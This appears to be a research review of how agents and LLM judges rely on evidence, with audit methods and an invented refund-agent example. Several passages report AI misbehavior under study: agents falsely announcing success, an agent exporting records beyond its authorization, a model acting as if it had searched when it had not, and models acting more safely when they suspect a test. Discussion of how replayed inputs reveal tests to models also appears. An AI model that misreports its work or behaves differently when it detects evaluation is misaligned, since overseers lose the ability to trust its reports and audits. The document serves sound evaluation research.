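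The researchers fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld's own training tasks or on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld-trained model succeeded more often on AppWorld in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but this advantage disappeared when each model was scored on its best of ten attempts. Over ten attempts, the AppWorld-trained model used the solution at least once on only 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained model.

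They conclude that narrow fine-tuning reduces curiosity. But the experiment compares two kinds of fine-tuning without results for the original model, so it can't show whether narrow training reduced curiosity or broad training increased it. Training on software-repair tasks had the opposite effect in its own domain, where the model trained on them used the solution in 21.5% of SWE-Bench runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on terminal tasks.

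The researchers suspect that agents learn to overlook surprises because the runs they imitate contain so few. An expert's commands nearly always return what the expert expected, so the agent learns to fetch particular information and continue with its plan. Three attempts to train agents out of this habit failed, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared during a run.

### Learning to predict what the environment returns

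Standard fine-tuning on recorded runs trains a model to reproduce the agent's actions. The model reads the observations but doesn't learn to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether it should. If $A$ is the set of action tokens in a recorded run (the word fragments that the agent wrote) and $O$ the set of observation tokens, their training minimizes

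$$L = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|},$$

where $p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_i$ after reading everything before it. With $\lambda = 0$, the model learns only from the actions. With $\lambda = 1$, it learns equally from each action token and observation token, so it has to anticipate what a command will return.

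Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 recorded terminal runs and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. To find out whether the content of the observations mattered, they also trained versions with observations from other runs or with unrelated computer logs.

| Training | Success in one attempt (%) | At least one success in four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Actions and real observations | 7.9 | 16.1 |
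| Actions and shuffled observations | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Actions and unrelated logs | 7.9 | 16.9 |

Shuffled observations roughly halved the success rate, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that correct pairing matters. But unrelated logs were also mismatched with the actions, and they did no worse than real observations. A likely explanation is that the model learns false connections from shuffled terminal output, which looks like a genuine result of the command, but can recognize the logs as irrelevant. At this stage, the comparison shows that misleading observations hurt performance, but not that learning from real ones helps.

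The benefit appeared only after further training with reinforcement learning. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then succeeded in 7.2% of single attempts if it had learned from observations and 5.6% if it had learned only from actions. For Qwen3-8B, learning from observations lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. That increase is from 21 tasks to 24, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report no reinforcement learning on the models trained with shuffled observations or unrelated logs, so it is unclear whether the later gains require correctly paired observations.

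They also measured how well the models predicted terminal output in recorded runs not used for training. After fine-tuning, the model trained only on actions did worse than before, while the one trained on observations improved. This fits the idea that imitating actions can weaken a model's ability to predict what its commands will do, which may make an agent less likely to detect a surprising result. However, predicting an observation is different from acting on it, so researchers could test the connection by putting solutions in both models' environments, or withholding decisive records from them, and comparing how the models respond.

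## Judges of agent failures compared with predictors that do not read the run

Language models also read the records of agents' runs, as the judge in the planted-solution experiments did. Developers use such judges to find the step where a failed run went wrong, a task called failure attribution. A judge may not use the run it is given, just as an agent may ignore its observations. If the errors in a benchmark usually occur at the same point in the run, or if the steps containing them have recognizable wording, a simple program can pick the right step without working out what happened.

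Two papers from October 2026 compared judges with programs of this kind. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao tested predictors that see only part of a run, and whether judges follow the cues these predictors use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that use only a step's position.

### Finding the error one step at a time

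Xu and Gao's main predictor is a simple classifier that scores each step from the words in it and picks the step with the highest score. It can't compare the content of different steps, so if an agent acts as though it has found a book, the classifier can't check whether an earlier step showed that the book was missing.

They tried the classifier on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers injected one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step is at fault. In 311 of the runs, an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. After training on other tasks, the classifier found the injected error in all 311. GPT-4.1 read the whole run and found it in 58.8%. In 3,276 runs of another agent, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors from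 the agent's written reasoning alone.

A classifier can therefore predict these labels from single steps, but the cue isn't always an artifact. In one run, the agent decides to substitute a CD for a cellphone, a mistake that a careful reader could spot from the step alone. In others, the reasoning contains odd phrases such as "Repetitive loop". The classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after Xu and Gao deleted the recurring phrases and retrained it. Their tests don't separate plainly stated mistakes from subtler traces of the injection.

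The injection left a second cue in ALFAgent's runs. An instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step caused the error, and the steps after that contain no written reasoning. The last step with reasoning is the error in 310 of the 311 runs, so a program can find the error by checking only which steps contain reasoning.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak in its own data for a different audit, one that looks for capabilities an agent has but doesn't need. In one of its six data sources, the necessary capability always came first in the list. A rule that used only this order found all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no false alarms.

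### Gains and losses against the predictor

A judge and a restricted predictor can have the same accuracy and still be right about different runs. Let $B$ be the share of runs that both get right, $G$ the share that only the judge gets right (its gains) and $L$ the share that only the predictor gets right (the judge's losses). The judge's accuracy is $B+G$ and the predictor's is $B+L$, so the difference is

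$$(B+G)-(B+L) = G-L.$$

On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with natural ones, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current turn were each right on 82 of 163 failures. Both were right on only 36 of the same failures, so the classifier found 46 errors that GPT-4.1 missed. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, so it must have used something the classifier did not.

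| Errors found (%) | Classifier, current turn only | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected errors | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| 55 natural errors | 20.0 | 54.5 |
| All 163 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The tie depends on the benchmark's mix of injected and natural errors. It may also depend on the mix of subjects, because all the coding failures are injected and most of the agentic-task failures are natural. Within the agentic tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on injected errors fell from 45.7 to 12.5 points, and an advantage of 12.5 points could be due to chance.

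Reporting only the errors a judge finds and a baseline misses can make the judge look better than it is. In 168 runs of a video-searching agent, always choosing the final step would have been more accurate than GPT-4.1 (73.2% against 66.1%). GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors on earlier steps but missed 39 of the 123 on the final step. In 748 runs of a second video agent, it chose the final step 744 times. This looks like reliance on position, but the final step may also be where the failure is easiest to see. Xu and Gao didn't run their cue-moving test on the video runs because it edits written reasoning, which those runs lack.

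### Moving a cue while the error stays in place

Xu and Gao tested whether judges use the point where ALFAgent's reasoning stops by moving that point. A language model wrote a plausible sentence of reasoning for every later step that had none, so the reasoning continued to step 30, the end of the run. The error and all the original text did not change. A judge that picks the last step with reasoning should now answer 30.

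They tested ordinary judges and two small models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, with two training runs for each.

| Errors found (%) | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 / 99.7 | 64.0 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0 / 99.7 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
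| One-step classifier | 100.0 | 91.0 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had originally given 361 correct answers at the point where the reasoning stopped, and none of them moved to step 30. These judges use the reasoning, since their accuracy fell to 15.1% when Xu and Gao deleted all of it, but they apparently don't use the place where it ends. They don't seem to rely on telltale phrases either. GPT-4.1 found only 8 of the 53 errors whose reasoning follows the "Repetitive loop" template, compared with 175 of the 257 other errors.

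The fine-tuned judges had learned to use the point where the reasoning stops as a cue. The added text lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, compared with 9 points for the one-step classifier. The classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its loss roughly measures how much the added text lowers performance for other reasons. In a further control, adding a bland sentence to every step after the error lowered the judges' scores by 1 to 59 points, while adding the same sentence before the error caused no loss in the two models tested.

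However, few of their answers moved to step 30. The smaller model mostly chose step 29, and no fine-tuned judge chose the new endpoint in more than 8.4% of its answers. An evaluator who counted only the answers that followed the cue exactly would have concluded that these judges ignored it, but the drop in accuracy showed that they depended on it.

For ALFAgent, Xu and Gao show that the labels are predictable, that judges fine-tuned on those labels rely on one of the cues, and that ordinary judges mostly don't. They did not test whether judges rely on such cues for AFTraj or the video runs, so their results there are only about the labels. Even on ALFAgent, ordinary judges may not compare steps. Rewording the faulty step barely affected them, but the rewording kept the step's claims, so a judge could be reacting to a claim that sounds wrong without checking it against the rest of the run.

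### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif use three positional rules, one that always names the first step, one the middle and one the last. They choose the best rule on half the runs, score it on the other half, and subtract its accuracy from the judge's.

The comparison uses failed customer-service runs from τ-bench. The label in each run is the decisive step, the one after which the task could no longer succeed. Most of these agents did nothing irreversible and gave up, so their runs have no such step. In those runs, the label is by convention the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run.

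| Decisive step named correctly (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, airline | Llama-3.1-70B, airline |
|---|---|---|
| Always the last step | 88 | 67 |
| Random step | 50 | 14 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 41 | 5 |
| The same judge, told about the convention | 85 | 31 |

On retail tasks, the last-step rule was right 96% of the time. The scores in the first column are high partly because 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one step, so any answer is right. Getting only those 14 runs right would give a score of 41%, so the Mistral judge may have been wrong on every longer run until the researchers told it about the convention.

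GPT-4o also scored below the last-step rule. In the 32 longer runs of the 70B agent, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times. It seems to have looked for the original cause of the failure, while the label marks when the agent gave up. Its low score is therefore partly due to a different definition of "decisive".

These results show that position predicts the labels, but not that the judges rely on position. They are evidence against the judges favoring the last step, since a judge that did so would have scored much higher. Naagarajan and Streif similarly note that a judge that scores below the rule has not demonstrated skill but may still have read the run.

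Position also predicts labels that other people wrote. In Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao picked either the final or the second-to-last step for each agent system, and this choice was correct in 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs. This may be because agents can recover from early errors, so the injected errors that turn success into failure tend to come late.

The original Who&When benchmark is less predictable. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced it, compared judges with random guessing and took their better scores as confirmation that the task needs language models. Positional rules are harder to beat than random guessing. The table also includes RAFFLES, a later attribution system, and two newer models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested those two models on what appear to be 63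 and 28 of the runs.

| Faulty step named correctly (%) | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Best of first, middle and last | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| Best single step number | 26.0 | 13.4 |
| Best original judge, 2025 | 25.4 | 8.6 |
| RAFFLES | 51.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

A rule that always names the second step did as well as the best judge of 2025 on the algorithm-generated runs. On the hand-crafted runs, that judge did slightly worse than the last-step rule, with five correct answers to the rule's seven. RAFFLES and the newer models score well above every positional rule, which is good evidence that they use the content of the runs.

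Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found 47.6% of the errors in the algorithm-generated runs, while asking the model directly found at most 14.3%. They conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about the error than their answers do. But a classifier trained on the labels can also learn where errors tend to fall, and the researchers compared it only with prompting. Always naming the second step finds 26% of the errors, which suggests that position could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

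### Decisive steps that replay can verify

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check which τ-bench failures have a decisive step. They repeated the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the database, stopping after each step to test whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. For example, if an agent cancels a reservation when it should change the flight, and the correct actions no longer work after that, the cancellation is the decisive step. If the agent only transfers the customer to a person, no step is decisive because the change remains possible throughout.

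Replay verified a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. The other failures have no point of no return to find, so a judge's score on them measures the judge's agreement with a labeling convention.

They then scored the positional rules on 38 failures with a verified step, apparently from a separate set of runs. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time (95% interval 29% to 61%), compared with 42.5% for a random step. The verified steps fell on average a little before the middle of the run, so naming the last step no longer helped. This supports the view that the rule's high scores came from the convention, but the test is small. Many of the runs must also have had very few steps for a random choice to score 42.5%, which leaves little room for any rule to do better.

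The share of failures with a verified step was 87.4% for telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. In the coding test, a step counted as decisive if the reference repair no longer made the tests pass. Under a looser definition, based only on whether the repair could still be applied to the files, 52.4% of runs became unrecoverable.

### Judging whether a run failed at all

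Judges that only decide whether a run failed need a blind baseline too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and injected one fault into each copy. The agent's final reply was unchanged in 200 of the 300 faulty runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault.

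The judge can't have detected faults that were absent from its input. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often as the faulty ones, so subtracting that false-positive rate leaves a detection rate of zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. But it rarely compared the reply with the record. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge caught one of these promises in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

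*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which the agent announces success but the database shows that it failed. Five judges were poor at telling these from real successes. Removing the agent's closing message improved four of them, which suggests that the message had misled them, though the improvements were small. In a preliminary test, Advani took runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing message to sound confident. This changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, although the agent's actions and their results were the same.

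## What the cases share and how to audit an agent

Four main causes can let a system score well without its evidence. The rest of the input may predict the evidence, the model may have memorized the answer, the environment may be repetitive, or the scoring may reward a default action. Each cause has its own baseline and remedy.

| Cause | Examples | Baseline that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
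| The rest of the input predicts the evidence | Hypotheses in SNLI, the car's speed in nuScenes, scenes in LIBERO | A model trained without the evidence | Pairs of cases that differ only in the evidence and need different responses |
| The model memorized the answer | Web-search questions, college-level questions about figures | The same model without documents or images | Invented facts, or facts newer than the model |
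| The environment repeats itself | StarCraft battles, object positions in LIBERO | A fixed list of actions or a simple script | Varied starting points, and changes during the run |
| The scoring rewards a default action | Refusals in τ-bench, driving straight on in nuScenes | An agent that does nothing, or always does the same thing | Separate scores for cases that need different actions |

A remedy for one cause can leave the others in place. Questions about last month's events rule out memory, but a model can still guess the answer if the wording reveals it. Random starting positions don't help if an empty response passes.

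An agent can give a memorized answer even when its own reasoning contradicts it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but for only 20% of math and logic questions, where the agent had to work the answer out. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

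Several causes can also occur together. ALFWorld is a set of text games in which an agent does household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that searches each room in a fixed order, based on where such objects usually were in the training games, and checks only whether the object is at each stop. The script solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, while the benchmark's own expert program solved 90.3%.

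The fixed order works because the layouts are so similar. The script didn't need the description of the scene, because the game lists the possible actions at every step and includes taking the bowl only when the bowl is there. A version that read only this list also solved every game. When Chen and Chen added false "take" actions at every stop, the list-only version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions still solved every game.

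### Step 1: Name the evidence and the right responses

An auditor should first write down which facts each important action depends on and every place where the agent could find them. Missing one of those places can make the result misleading. GiGPO-7B, a trained agent, solved 91.8% of the same ALFWorld games normally and 74.6% when Chen and Chen emptied every scene description. It solved 83.6% when they kept the descriptions but added the false actions to the list of available actions, and only 23.9% when they made both changes. An auditor who had only emptied the descriptions might have concluded that the agent hardly used its observations, although it was reading the same facts from the list. Some of the drop to 23.9% may have occurred because the agent had never seen false actions in training.

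Every altered version of a case also needs a right response, which the auditor should fix before running anything. For the agent in the opening example, which refunds duplicate charges, the list could look like this:

| Charge record | Right response |
|---|---|
| Shows a duplicate charge | Pay the refund |
| Missing, but a bank statement has the same facts | Read the statement, then pay |
| Missing, with no other source | Don't pay, and ask a person |
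| Shows two separate orders | Refuse |

An agent should look up what it can before it refuses or asks a person, as SafeActBench requires. If the auditor also plants a conflicting note from an unreliable source, the agent may be right to disregard the note.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which withholds safety evidence from agents, has examples of both kinds of error. In one run, MiMo-V2.5-Flash was asked to export the records of three customers, although the full authorization allowed only two. It carried out the export without consulting an available audit source. In another run, the agent recovered the missing evidence that an invoice was unpaid, but then asked a person to confirm the supplier. The benchmark counts this as a false abstention. Some auditors would accept the question because the invoice data did not name the supplier, which is a good reason to decide in advance how to score such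 cases.

### Step 2: Run the crude baselines

The easiest baseline to run is an agent that does nothing, like the one Zhu and colleagues used on τ-bench. An audit of a refund agent should include a baseline that always grants the refund and one that never does.

The auditor can test the scoring without running a model. Zhang and colleagues, who found that ComtradeBench gives nearly full marks to invented records, took a passing τ-bench run and corrupted one of its database changes while keeping the format intact. The score correctly fell from 1 to 0.

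Next, the auditor retrains a baseline on the customers' messages alone. If it can predict the right decision, the auditor needs pairs of cases with the same message but different records. For tasks with many steps, a script like the one for ALFWorld can serve as the baseline.

### Step 3: Change the evidence and keep the prompt

An agent may behave differently because its instructions changed along with the evidence. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) ran into this problem in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, which tests models on XiangqiBench, 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force a win against a chess program. In the sighted setting, the model received the current board after every move and could try out moves on a copy. In the restricted setting, it saw the board once and then had to keep track of the position from the moves. Across 12 models, the average win rate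 fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

The two settings also had different prompts. The restricted setting used a general prompt for blindfold play that described the standard opening position, although every game began from an endgame. Models often seem to have chosen moves for that opening. Of the illegal first-turn moves in this setting, 70.5% would have been legal in the standard opening, compared with 2.6% in the sighted setting. Two of the weaker models forfeited almost nine in ten of their restricted games before making a move.

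Chai and colleagues then reran the two strongest models with one shared endgame prompt, changing only the paragraphs about the board and the tools. They used positions that each model had won at least once in the sighted setting, with three games per position.

| Games won (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 positions | GPT-5.5, 21 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Board updates and tools | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Board updates only | 33.3 | 25.4 |
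| Tools only | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Neither | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| Original restricted setting, same positions | 20.0 | 9.5 |

Removing both the board updates and the tools lowered the models' win rates by 6.7 and 1.6 points, and either difference could be due to chance. In the original restricted setting, win rates were another 22 and 29 points lower. Most of the apparent effect of restricted observation on these positions therefore came from the prompt and other differences between the settings. The new runs also corrected a faulty message about whether a king was in check, so the last row isn't a perfect comparison. With only about 60 games per cell, it is unclear why removing one aid lowered win rates more than removing both.

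For the refund agent, the auditor needs a prompt that fits every version of the test, such as "Use the records available to you." A prompt that says "the full record is attached" would be false when the charge record is missing.

The replacement also needs checking. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that, in a simulated customer database, a query in an unrecognized format returned an empty result instead of an error. Agents that had asked a reasonable question therefore wrongly concluded that no customers matched. This and three other silent faults changed the agents' behavior, and 51 runs had to be thrown out. In a refund audit, an agent could take an empty result to mean that the charge doesn't exist, which is a reason to refuse the refund. A message that the record is temporarily unavailable would withhold the evidence without supplying a false fact.

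### Step 4: Choose the turn to change

An observation can matter at one point in a run and be useless at another. In *Agent-Omit*, Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on WebShop, a simulated online store. They removed the observation from one turn and let the agent finish, repeating this for each of the first 12 turns and averaging over 200 tasks. Removing the observation at turn 2, 4 or 6 saved text without lowering accuracy, but removing a later one lowered accuracy significantly. Even-numbered turns are unlikely to matter less than odd ones, so part of the pattern may be chance. Still, an auditor who tested only turn 2 would have missed the agent's dependence on later observations.

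Removing evidence can also help. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the tool results from an agent's last five turns and replaced older ones with a placeholder. The agent kept its own earlier reasoning and could reopen any page.

| Accuracy (%) | All results kept | Old results masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9 | 74.6 |
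| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The first model gained 11.7 points, apparently because the masking removed clutter that it had trouble filtering out. Stronger models gained little or lost accuracy. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the 4.8-point loss would amount to only five questions.

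Masking old results barely changed GPT-OSS-120B's score on BrowseComp-Plus, but those results may still have been useful to the model. Masking corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, and the model made 69 more tool calls per question. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, masking corrected about three times as many answers as it made wrong. An audit should therefore count the changes in each direction and record extra tool calls as well as the final score.

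Masking an old result differs from withholding it from the start, because the agent may already have written the key fact into its reasoning. To test whether the refund agent uses the charge record, the auditor should change the record when the agent first opens it and in every later copy.

### Step 5: Replay a prefix or run the whole task

The auditor can rerun the whole task with each version of the record, or replay the recorded beginning of one run, called a prefix, and change only the record that comes back. Whole runs show what a user would experience, including whether the agent opens the record at all and whether it looks elsewhere when the record is missing. A fixed prefix gives a cleaner comparison of how the agent responds to the record, as when Yuan and colleagues kept the crop request and changed only the returned image, but it doesn't cover runs in which the agent never opens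 the record.

After the change, the tools have to respond to what the agent does. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen first action from its list of options. At the next step, the altered run and the original one chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The rest of the original recording was then of little use because it described pages the altered run might never visit.

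*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) handled this by rebuilding the environment. For coding tasks from SWE-bench, the method repeats the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the system and then lets an agent continue live. This recreated the earlier state exactly in 707 of 708 branches. The experiment changed the model mid-run, not the evidence, but the same procedure would work for changed evidence.

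The prefix must stop before the agent has reasoned about the record. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested pairs of task histories that differed only in whether a log file was locked. When two Qwen models wrote their own reasoning, one moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104, and neither ever moved the locked file. When both histories contained the same ready-made reasoning, the lock changed the action in at most two pairs. An auditor who changed the charge record but left the old reasoning in place could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores records.

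An audit of whole runs should separately count the runs that end without a decision. An agent that runs out of steps while looking for better evidence can seem to depend on that evidence more than it does, as the forced-answer control showed for visual tools.

### Step 6: Rerun with the same evidence

Agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model. Ranking the models from a single run gave the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

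Switching off random sampling doesn't always remove this variation. Gonuguntla had each model continue from a recorded prefix of its own run, always picking the most probable word. One model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of these reruns, and another did so in about half. The two models ran with different number formats, which can cause small calculation differences that change the chosen word.

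The rerun should use the same procedure as the altered cases. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests repairs to failed runs, includes a placebo that restores the environment, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. If the placebo alone changes the result, the auditor can't credit the repair with fixing the run.

Another useful control is an edit that shouldn't matter, such as reordering a list. Chen and Chen found that such edits changed GiGPO-7B's actions by 0.21 on the distance measure defined at the start, compared with 0.20 for sampling again.

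If a language model grades the runs, the auditor should repeat the grading too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across repeated runs of two agents. They varied almost as much, by 0.8 to 0.95 points, when the grader judged the same runs again.

### Step 7: Compare the cases in pairs

Because every case appears in several versions, the auditor can compare versions of the same case. This pairing removes much of the variation that arises because some requests are easier to approve than others. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's 2024 recommendation to use paired differences and to account for related questions.

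Let $n$ be the number of cases, $b$ the number in which the agent paid with the original record but not with the altered one, and $c$ the number in which it did the reverse. The change in the payment rate is $(b-c)/n$. Each case contributes 1, −1 or 0 to this average, so its standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,},$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

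### An invented refund agent

The following agent and its results are invented. An auditor prepares three versions of each of 200 refund requests, one with a charge record that permits the refund, one with a record that forbids it and one with the record withheld. The agent pays the refund in 92% of cases when the record permits it, 61% when the record is withheld and 55% when the record forbids it. When the auditor reruns the requests with the permitting record, the agent changes its decision in 6% of cases.

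| Comparison | Stopped paying ($b$) | Started paying ($c$) | Fall in payments (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting record, run again | 6 | 6 | 0 | −3.4 to 3.4 |
| Permitting to missing | 66 | 4 | 31 | 24.0 to 38.0 |
| Permitting to forbidding | 78 | 4 | 37 | 29.8 to 44.2 |
| Missing to forbidding | 27 | 15 | 6 | −0.3 to 12.3 |

For the missing record, the standard error is $\sqrt{70-62^2/200}\,/\,200 = 0.0356$, or 3.56 points, which gives the interval of 7 points on either side of 31. The three payment rates alone are not enough for this calculation, because they give only the difference between $b$ and $c$.

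The auditor should compare the 6% with the share of decisions that changed when the record was missing, which was 70 out of 200, or 35%. The auditor should not subtract the 6% from the 31 points, because random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out in the average.

The auditor can conclude that the record affects what the agent does, because falls of 31 and 37 points would be very unlikely if it had no effect. But the agent still pays more than half of the refunds that the record forbids (interval 48% to 62%), which is a serious failure whatever the cause.

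A stricter measure counts the cases in which the agent decided correctly both times, paying with the permitting record and refusing with the forbidding one. There are 78 of these (39%). When the agent was rerun with nothing changed, it paid the first time but not the second in six cases, which gives a rough idea of how many of the 78 could be luck.

The difference between a missing record and one that forbids the action is less certain, because its interval just includes zero. The agent may respond mainly to the lack of clear permission and hardly at all to an explicit prohibition. More cases could settle this.

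The auditor can't conclude from a forbidden refund alone that the agent ignored the record. The agent may never have opened the record, or it may have read it and misunderstood the rule. The auditor can use the log to find the runs in which the agent didn't open the record, and could replay the others up to the lookup, changing one field in the record at a time.

The 6% also applies only to the permitting record. If an agent pays in a given case with probability $p$, two runs of that case disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. With the record missing, the agent might always pay in 61% of cases and never in the rest, and reruns would never disagree. It might instead have a 61% chance of paying in every case, and two runs of the same case would disagree nearly half the time. The first pattern would suggest that the decision depends on something in particular requests, and the second that it is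 close to a coin toss. To tell which it is, the auditor also has to rerun the cases with the record missing.

The intervals assume that the 200 cases are independent. If the auditor made them from 20 templates, with ten cases each, cases from the same template would tend to succeed or fail together. If the effects within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times 0.1}$, or about 1.4, and the interval for the missing record would widen to roughly 21 to 41 points. The fall would still be clear, but the comparison between missing and forbidding records would be even less certain.

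### Running the comparison in deployment

Ordinary monitoring could miss this agent's failure. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and the record rules out a refund in 5% of them. It would wrongly pay about 275 refunds a day but still make the right decision in about 90% of cases. An agent that always paid would be right in 95% of cases, so choosing agents by overall success rate would favor one that ignores the record.

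The operator could run the audit on a sample of live requests. When the agent opens a charge record, the system saves a copy of the run, and the real request continues normally. The system then starts separate branches from the copy. One receives the same record again, another receives no record, and a third receives a record that calls for the opposite decision. The branches can read data but can't pay anyone, because false records must never reach an agent that controls real money. The system records any refund they attempt.

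A 1% sample means 100 requests and 300 extra branches a day. If branches are no longer than full runs, they add at most about 3% to the computing cost of the original runs, since each starts partway through. If the agent behaved like the invented one, a day's sample would measure the effect of a missing record to within about 10 points, and a week's to within about 4. Staff time would probably cost more than computing, because someone has to check that each altered record is consistent and changes which decision is right.

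The main technical difficulty is making the tools respond realistically. An agent that finds no charge record may look for a bank statement or message a colleague, and the branch must supply a believable response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues faced this problem at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They replayed real conversations up to a certain point and had a new model write the next response. For coding agents, a second model simulated the tools. When this simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, a model trying to tell the real run from the simulated one was wrong 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

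Small mismatches can still have large effects. In the ChatGPT part of the same study, Williams and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They estimated 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one.

An agent may also notice that an input is artificial and behave more carefully. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks may be both safer and easier to recognize as tests. If the suspicion did cause it, an audit would make the agent look better than it is.

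Replaying real requests removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify runs, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But these replays left the earlier conversation unchanged, and an evidence audit has to change something in it.

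The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, including tool responses. A refund request is an ordinary task, so the clues would mostly come from the environment. For example, a changed charge might no longer match the account total, or the replay software might leave traces.

Altering an agent's inputs can leave traces that are hard to see. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that a common testing program had inserted hidden formatting tags into replayed messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it had not written the messages itself, and removing them substantially changed how often models made such judgments. The study concerned a model's own earlier messages, not tool results, but an auditor can check for similar traces in tool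 results by comparing the raw text of real and altered inputs.

The auditor can also send some records through the editing software with only an irrelevant field changed. If the agent becomes more cautious with these records too, it is probably reacting to the editing. Real outages provide another check, because the charge record is missing without anyone staging it. If the agent pays much more often during an outage than in the matching test, the test probably underestimates the problem.
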